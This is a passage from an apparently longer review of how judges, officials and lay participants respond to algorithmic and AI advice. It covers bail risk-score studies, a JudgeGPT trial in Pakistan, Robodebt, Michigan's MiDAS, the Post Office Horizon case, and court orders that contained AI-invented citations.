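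Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that advice predicting no new crime influenced participants more than advice predicting one. Their counts suggest that this was because no-crime advice had more chances to change predictions. Before seeing the advice, participants predicted a crime when the tool predicted none 1,149 times, and predicted no crime when the tool predicted one only 309 times. After they saw the advice, the first kind of disagreement fell by 18% and the second by 26%. When participants initially disagreed with the tool, advice predicting a crime was, if anything, more persuasive.

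Follow-up studies tried to change how much people used the tool. Telling them after every case what the defendant had really done made no detectable difference. Neither did paying them 20 pence for each correct prediction and deducting the same for each wrong one. Paying them to agree with the tool raised the share of changed predictions by six to eight percentage points. Each version had only 20 participants, and the estimate for the accuracy payment has a margin of nearly four points either way, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

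Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 online workers estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each worker saw 25 defendants. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from a tool that the researchers had built to resemble those in American courts. They scored each prediction as

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not.

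People without the tool earned an average of 0.756 and people with it earned 0.786, while the tool alone would have earned 0.807. The advice helped, but people lost some of the benefit by departing from it. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the tool's scores did better than the tool. The most confident participants tended to do worst.

This is the opposite of automation bias, since most participants would have done better by following the machine more closely. They saw only the five facts that the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex. Because they had no unusual facts about the case that would justify overriding the score, they could add little except noise by departing from it.

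Some of that noise ran along racial lines. To measure how far the tool moved people, Green and Chen calculated

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

for each defendant, where c is the average prediction from people without the tool, t is the average from people with it, and r is the tool's score. If people without the tool say 30%, the tool says 50% and people with it say 42%, its influence is 0.6. When the tool gave a lower risk than people would have given unaided, its influence was the same for Black and white defendants. When it gave a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones.

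That is a 26% stronger influence in relative terms, but the difference in predicted risk is small. Scores above the average unaided prediction raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. When predictions are averaged by defendant, this gap could be due to chance, but an analysis of individual predictions gives stronger evidence for a gap of about the same size.

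Participants also predicted a higher risk than the tool more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%), and a lower risk less often (29.2% against 37.2%). Race did not explain these departures from the tool's score once Green and Chen controlled for other facts, such as criminal record. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. A court could not prevent this by removing race from the tool's inputs, because the tool never used race.

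### A judge and an AI that disagree

If people are especially inclined to trust machines, they should follow a machine's opinion more readily than the same opinion from a human. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) compared the two in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*. In Japan, lay judges sit with professional judges and help to decide both the verdict and the sentence. In two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, people read about a murder and learned that a veteran judge and an AI disagreed about the sentence. For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the rest, the recommendations were reversed. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

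Some versions had mitigating circumstances, such as a wife killing a husband who regularly beat her. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the human judge in those cases, where understanding emotion seems to matter. Participants were more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, but they showed no preference between the judge's recommendation and the AI's.

With over 800 people on each side of the comparison, a strong preference would probably have shown up. People may have given the two opinions equal weight, or they may have ignored both and decided from the facts. A group that received no recommendations would have distinguished between these explanations, but the design had none. A suspended sentence for the abused wife is neither correct nor incorrect, so the experiments measure deference rather than the ability to spot an error.

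### Would judges behave the same way?

The experiments that planted errors can establish cause because the researchers knew which advice was false and controlled who saw it and when. But none of the legal experiments involved judges deciding real cases. Agudo and colleagues justify using laypeople by citing a 2021 paper by Green and Chen for the claim that laypeople and professionals behave alike. The cockpit research gives that claim some support, since students and trained pilots both followed false instructions that other instruments contradicted.

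In their 2019 paper, Green and Chen gave reasons to doubt that their results with online workers apply to judges. Judges know more about pretrial risk, and experts tend to be less willing to take advice. In a survey they mention, fewer than 10% of judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. On the other hand, a judge sees a defendant's face and hears a name, so the racial differences could be larger in court. Judges and laypeople can also differ in ways unrelated to machines. In the war crimes appeal described earlier, law students ignored the defendant's character, but federal judges did not.

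A judge who can send someone to jail has more reason to check advice than a student earning course credit, but may have less time to do so because of thousands of other cases. Agudo and colleagues made the AI's errors easy to catch by having every witness contradict it, whereas only one line in a long file may reveal a real error. The advice in all these experiments was a brief instruction, rating or recommendation. A language model's memo also gives reasons, which might persuade a reader or expose the mistake.

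Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that hypothetical cases would be a poor test of real judges, because judges come from different courts and have different experience with such tools. But randomly assigning judges to correct or incorrect advice would tend to balance those differences, as it does for laypeople. Recruiting enough judges is a more serious obstacle, but not a prohibitive one. If wrong advice affected judges as strongly as it affected first judgments in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, a study of about 85 judges, each deciding one case, would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half that size with the same probability would take about 350 judges.

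## Studies of judges using machine advice in real courts

Court records cover far more judges than a researcher could recruit for an experiment, and they record decisions that jailed or released real people. But researchers don't plant the errors in the advice, as they can in an experiment, so they have to work out afterwards which advice was wrong, and two obstacles make this difficult.

### What court records leave out

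A researcher can see whether a defendant misses court only if a judge released that defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score does not solve it, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason the score leaves out. If 20 people have the same score and the judge jails the two who told a cellmate they planned to run, the outcomes of the other 18 are a poor guide to what those two would have done.

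Judges also have aims besides prediction, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as the omitted payoff problem. A judge may spare a 19-year-old from prison out of mercy while expecting another offence. A researcher who treats every sentence as a prediction would count that decision as a mistake. The problem is smaller at bail hearings, where the law often requires judges to consider little except the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Much of the best field research is therefore about bail.

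### Bail judges and a simulated algorithm

The best-known comparison of bail judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases, where researchers can see only what released defendants did, not what jailed defendants would have done. They used differences between judges to deal with this problem, called selective labels. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers know what the lenient judge's 90 did after release, so they can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest to jail and compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the strict judge released.

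According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the additional defendants jailed by strict judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the top. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They were most likely to release a high-risk person when the current charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people facing a serious charge as dangerous. Judges apparently gave too much weight to the current charge, which is the most conspicuous fact in the file.

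In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These are upper limits for a court that always follows the algorithm, so they do not predict what judges would do if it only advised them.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime. Such a model copies a judge's usual response to the recorded facts and leaves out the effects of unrecorded facts and noise. If the unrecorded facts had helped the judges more than the noise hurt them, leaving out both would have made the decisions worse.

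The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data more cautiously, making weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred improved results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how a court weighs a needless detention against a missed court date.

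### What judges do when they override a score

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures from the advice were associated with a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient ones.

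In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, always following the advice would have produced shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. It also doesn't show whether the overrides were mistakes. A judge who departed from the score for someone with a steady job may have predicted reoffending better than the score did, or may have thought it wrong to make that person lose the job. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify for either reason.

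Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges released defendants in 54% of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention, and detained them in 12% of the cases where it recommended release. They still responded to the algorithm, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

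A judge can depart from a score because the judge is stricter or more lenient, or because the judge has a different view of who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate. For this, they had to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone below a given score. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 14% of those released get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%. This works because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so they all saw similar defendants.

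On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 750 more people over the period. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts, so a court could not identify the better judges by counting overrides. The difference seems to come from facts that the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group from the recorded facts, and only the stronger judges did better than the model of their group, while the weaker judges did worse. Kleinberg's finding that noise outweighs unrecorded facts may therefore be true of most judges but not all.

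The stronger judges were less likely to release a defendant when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

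These judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The useful facts therefore came from the report rather than the defendant's manner. This complicates the idea of letting judges override the tool only when they can name a fact it did not use. An out-of-state address would meet that test, so a court would also have to ask whether the fact predicts anything.

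Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the only notable difference in their backgrounds. The evidence that some judges can improve on a score is stronger than the evidence for how they do it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail score described earlier. A clerk numbered cases in sequence, and staff gave the judge a printout of the score and its recommendation only if the number was even. The score recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court and requires no money upfront. The judge also had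 a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The researchers call the decision-makers judges, but they are court commissioners and need not follow the score, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often judges imposed cash bail with and without a machine-generated score. Across 1,891 cases, judges granted 705 signature bonds with the score and 705 without it. The score still affected decisions, moving some toward cash bail and others away from it.

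| Score's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge had not seen the score | Cash bail when the judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Showing the score therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the 30.1% disagreement rate without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the score followed it 70% of the time, but that figure is the agreement rate for judges who had not seen the recommendation.

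PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing that may be typical of those cases. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, the defence asked for a signature bond, and the court official called it "a close call" and followed the score. Using a score to settle a close case is sensible and is not in itself automation bias.

The trial also measured errors, meaning either giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble or demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can count the second kind directly, because of selective labels, but random assignment allows a comparison. Imai and colleagues show how with their counts of new crimes.

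| After a signature bond | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| New crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.07 percentage points, and correct ones rose by 0.67. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble, so the rise in correct signature bonds implies that 0.67 points fewer of these people had to post cash. The total error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points, but with these raw counts, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, call their estimates relatively precise and found no significant change for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

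This result does not show that the judges used the score well. If seeing the score moved decisions only towards it, about 5.6% of decisions changed. Even if all of those changes were mistakes, the error rate would have risen by only 5.6 percentage points, which a trial of this size might have missed. Both analyses also cover only the first 12 months of a 30-month trial. Griffin, Danser and colleagues later reported on the trial to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024).

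Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that always following the score would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. Their comparison measures something different from the one in the mid-Atlantic city, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so releasing everyone on a signature bond would have been right about 95% of the time on that measure. Strict recommendations do badly on that measure even if the score ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by holding the release rate constant.

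### When a recommendation shares the blame

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges respond more to advice on what to do than to a prediction. Judges there already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared those cases with high-risk ones, which carried no such recommendation. Near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new about them from the prediction.

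Albright's explanation is that the advice changes how much blame a judge faces. A judge who releases someone against the advice takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but if the advice was to release, whoever designed it takes some. This differs from automation bias as psychologists define it, because the judge need not have trusted the machine or overlooked anything. But it can have the same effect on an unusual case. A judge who finds the hospital letter and believes it may still detain the defendant because the score would make a release hard to defend.

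Albright also cites a study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues (2012), the closest thing to a planted-error experiment in real courts. It examined cases where somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake changed the sentences, so the judges did not fully correct for the errors. A person had made these mistakes, so the effect may be ordinary anchoring rather than trust in a machine.

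### Why officials in Catalonia seldom disagree

Prison officials in Catalonia reportedly disagreed with their risk tool, RisCanvi, in only 3.2% of cases, although few of the people it rated high-risk reoffended. The 3.2% figure is second-hand and may be inaccurate. If it is roughly right, Catalan officials disagreed far less often than the Wisconsin judge, who departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases after seeing it.

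Some of the gap may arise because the counts measure different things. The Catalan officials confirm or change a risk rating, whereas an American judge decides how to act on one. A judge can grant release while accepting that the defendant is high-risk, which counts as an override in Wisconsin even though the judge agrees with the rating. Staff who supply some of a tool's inputs can also prevent a disagreement before the rating appears, by answering a doubtful question differently.

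The number of overrides also depends on how much effort and risk each one involves. If confirming a rating takes one click and changing it requires a written explanation, a busy official has a reason to confirm it. Albright's liability argument applies especially to prison leave, since an official who lowers a high-risk prisoner's rating could face serious consequences if that prisoner commits a crime.

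The 3.2% figure also lacks a baseline. In Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the score 69.9% of the time without seeing it, so the score did not cause most of the later agreement. If most Catalan prisoners are obviously low-risk, officials would agree with the tool about them without seeing its rating. Measuring deference would require asking some officials for their own rating before they see the tool's.

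A low reoffending rate in the high-risk group also does not prove that the officials endorsed mistakes, because a "high" rating can stand for a probability well below 50%, and prisoners who stay locked up because of the rating have little chance to reoffend. The crude label and near-total agreement are consistent with automation bias, but these figures cannot establish it.

### A language model in Pakistan's trial courts

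The largest field experiment with a language model in courts took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave trial judges access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question, and cites them in footnotes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups:

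- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and included practice in checking citations. It increased use. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had access and the general course.

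Districts with more judges in the first wave of targeted training, in March 2024, resolved more cases that year. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in that wave, and that share corresponded to 1,848 additional cases a year, or 6.3%. If those judges did all the additional work, they must have resolved about 32% more cases each. That is a large increase for a tool that judges opened about three times every two weeks, while deciding roughly 52 cases in the same period. Their colleagues may also have benefited, or something else may have improved in the same districts.

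Mehmood and colleagues randomised judges, not districts, so a district's exposure probably also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered for the course. Courts with keen judges may have been improving anyway. The districts looked similar beforehand, and the result held up in several statistical checks, but the official figures cover only one year after the training. The study provides good evidence that targeted training led judges to use the tool, but weaker evidence for the size of the increase in resolved cases.

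In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the outcome and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT for something closer to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much guidance. Targeted training shifted judges' use towards improving text and summarising, and away from open legal questions, where models are more likely to invent law and a judge has more to check.

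### Why appeals cannot show whether judges adopted wrong answers

Appeals did not rise with the number of resolved cases. At the level of exposure associated with 6.3% more resolved cases, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, or less than 1% of the average rate. This decline is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. Mehmood and colleagues take it as a sign that the increase in resolved cases did not reduce quality.

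However, an appeal requires someone to notice a mistake and have the money and time to challenge it. If JudgeGPT states the wrong time limit for a claim and the judge dismisses a tenant's case because of it, a tenant without a lawyer may not know that the limit is wrong. If the judgment reads clearly and cites a real statute, the tenant may be less likely to appeal it than a correct judgment that is badly written.

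The overall appeal rate can also hide errors if other changes offset their effect. If clearer judgments prevent two appeals per 1,000 cases and wrong statements of law cause one, the rate falls by one per 1,000. Reversals would be more informative than appeals, but they may take years in Pakistan's courts.

The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. It picked the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with GPT's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). GPT's choices are therefore a reasonable substitute for a lawyer's overall impression of two texts.

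But an overall impression is a poor test of whether an opinion gets the law right. In the Polish exam described earlier, GPT-4o gave high marks for legal provisions to drafts that the examiners had given zero. A grader who sees only the opinion also cannot tell when it fails to mention a letter in the case file.

Mehmood and colleagues collected the chat logs and about 4,000 opinions by participating judges, which provide much of the material for a more direct test. Lawyers could identify wrong answers in the logs and check whether the same mistakes appear in the opinions. A fair test would also count mistakes by judges without JudgeGPT, since they also get the law wrong.

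### Do judges rely too much on machine advice?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on machine advice. They point to judges' frequent overrides, the small effects in the Wisconsin trial, and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the Virginia score influenced judges less over time. If judges treated scores as a substitute for thinking, the scores should have had more influence, and that influence should not have faded.

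This is a convincing description of how American judges usually treat risk scores, but it does not show that judges catch the scores' mistakes. A judge can override a fifth of all recommendations and still follow the mistaken ones. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that this is common, since most judges there chose their overrides no better than chance. Human review can therefore fail to catch machine errors even when judges do not trust the machine too much.

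The conclusion also depends on average effects, which can be small even if judges defer strongly in a few unusual cases. Those cases matter most for errors about unrecorded facts. None of the bail studies identified defendants whose files contradicted the score and then checked what the judge did. The research on miscalculated sentencing guidelines comes closest to such a test, and it found that wrong advice changed sentences.

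The review excludes document drafting and legal research, so its conclusion does not cover JudgeGPT or similar tools. Judges may well rely more on a draft than on a score, because a judge who rejects a ten-page draft has to write ten pages, whereas a bail judge who ignores a score only gives up one number. In Pakistan, judges with targeted training were still using JudgeGPT 40 weeks after they received access, whereas the influence of the Virginia score declined.

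A machine-written draft gives reasons and citations that a judge can check, and a judge who has already chosen the outcome may need only help with the wording. The Pakistani training encouraged this kind of use. It is harder to measure whether judges read these drafts closely enough than to measure how they use risk scores. Researchers can see from bail records when a judge departed from a recommendation, but they cannot tell from a published judgment which sentences a machine wrote or which ones the judge corrected.

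## Recorded failures in benefit agencies and courts, and who caught them

Some machine mistakes come to light when a person they harmed complains or an opposing lawyer looks up a citation. These cases cannot show how often machines err, but a public inquiry, several appeal courts and two judges' letters record in detail what went wrong and who noticed.

The largest recorded failures involved Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud software and the UK Post Office's accounting system. The first two applied fixed rules and the third kept accounts. None was a language model, so the harm did not depend on persuasive prose.

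### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services started Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The scheme averaged the annual figure across the year and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in every fortnight.

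Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were different and changed over time.)

| Per fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
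| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

The scheme would demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850, from someone who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. The annual total and the division were both correct, but averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

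The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor in line with the law on calculating income. The person who received the letter was best placed to see the error, but proving it could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Some people could not respond at all because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, which few people would hire a lawyer to dispute.

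### Why the tribunal rulings did not stop it

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. LSJ, an Australian law journal, recounts that in early 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging.

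In 2016, people who challenged their debts began to win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against the income-averaging method in 2017, and others made similar rulings. Each ruling applied to only one person's debt, so the department was able to keep averaging everyone else's income.

First-level rulings were not public, so the next claimant could not find or cite them. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made them public, but a claimant who had won had no reason to appeal. Only the department had a reason, and it chose not to. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that this shielded the government from bad publicity and that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Losing a public appeal could have ended the scheme, while giving up one small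 debt cost the department very little.

Even inside the government, the rulings did not reach everyone who needed them. The New Daily (2023) reported that the official who managed the appeals branch had not read a key ruling against averaging or the 2014 legal advice. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even if so, a branch that size could have sorted the decisions by the reason the government lost.

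APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. That month, after the government conceded, the Federal Court declared such a debt unlawful in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former recipient. A settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020, according to The New Daily. The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* reports that it had not carried out all of them by 2025.

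Automation bias explains only part of this failure. An official who accepts an average without asking for payslips is relying on a machine instead of looking for evidence. But the scheme's managers had evidence against the method from the start, and many debts went out without any official examining them. The tribunal members, who did look at individual cases, caught the error repeatedly but had no power to change the program.

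### Michigan and the Post Office

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. Its MiDAS system, which started in October 2013, could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March then appeared to have hidden income. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment.

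Claimants and legal aid lawyers exposed the problem by challenging individual findings and then suing, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. When it later reviewed its old findings, it determined that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 made without any human involvement were wrong, as were about 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken part. Staff therefore missed thousands of errors, but the difference between the two rates does not show how many they caught, because the cases they handled may have been stronger to begin with. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement in 2022, after its Supreme Court had ruled that the claimants could seek damages.

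The Post Office case lasted longer and sent people to prison. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters who ran the branches repay these shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that drew on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

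English criminal courts once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters had to supply that evidence but were poorly placed to get it. They could see that the totals were wrong but not why, and the error logs that might have explained it belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

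Sub-postmasters were the first to notice the faults in Horizon, and some reported them within a year or two. Computer Weekly published several of their stories in 2009. After 555 sub-postmasters sued together, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* in December 2019 that faults in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

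A judge who applied the presumption was following the law, and may not have been personally inclined to trust computers. The effect was still much the same as automation bias, because judges treated the machine's figure as proof and a person's denial as what a guilty person would say.

### Two federal orders that staff drafted with AI

The court failures of 2025 and 2026 involved language models, and most began with invented law. Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out false material in them. Both judges explained what had happened that October, in letters responding to questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

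Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. According to Bloomberg Law, it contained case quotations that did not exist. Defence counsel reported the errors on 22 July, and the judge withdrew the opinion. In a letter, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual citation checks. Until then, Neals had only told staff verbally not to use AI for research or drafting.

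On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The appeal court found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that were not in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who did not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers objected within two days, and Wingate replaced the order a day later.

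Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had supposedly skipped the normal review. The judge called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight" and said that under a new procedure, a second clerk reviews every draft and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case.

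This explanation does not account for the corrected order, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeal decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today pointed this out on 28 July, five days after the correction, according to *Federal Judge's Order* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A judge who knew that an AI tool had introduced errors into the first version had good reason to look up every citation in the second. Wingate's letter, written almost three months after the news report, does not mention the citation.

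In August 2025 Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction on 22 October 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. According to an extract from the opinion quoted in *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, the invented case had come up at oral argument. By then it had been in the record for more than a year.

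The appeal court vacated the injunction both because of the false material and because it thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It also suggested that the judge's "AI agent" might have misused the law, though Wingate's letter does not show that Perplexity produced the legal argument in the later injunction. One of the three appeal judges joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the result.

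In explaining why it changed judges, the court noted that Wingate had cut the invented facts without saying why the order should stand without them, according to passages reprinted in National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026). It expected an embarrassed judge to be tempted to prove that the first conclusion had been right. Correcting the text of a machine-assisted decision may therefore leave the conclusion in place. Similarly, in the Spanish experiments, a rating from a fictitious AI kept influencing people after it was no longer on the screen.

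Both judges removed the flawed versions from public view, saying that someone might otherwise cite them. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, and Wingate had described the errors as "clerical". Neither explanation mentioned AI, and the public learned of its use from the letters.

### Orders that lawyers wrote and judges signed

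In many American trial courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it. This saves time, but a false citation in the draft can easily end up in the ruling.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the husband notified his wife of the lawsuit only by a published notice, and the trial court granted the divorce. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Writing for the appeal court, Watkins (2025) notes that the husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order.

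The wife pointed out the fictitious cases when she asked for permission to appeal. The husband's lawyer never answered this point. The court granted permission on 18 July 2024 and vacated the order on 30 June 2025, so the order stood for at least 11 months. Of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief, 11 were invented or irrelevant, including one cited to support a request for fees. The court imposed the maximum penalty of US$2,500 and ordered a new hearing.

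The court suspected AI use but made no finding on it. It noted that the share of bad citations was consistent with a general-purpose language model, pointing to a Stanford study that found such models hallucinate at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The comparison is weak because how often a model gives wrong answers about real cases is a poor guide to how many citations in a brief will be fake.

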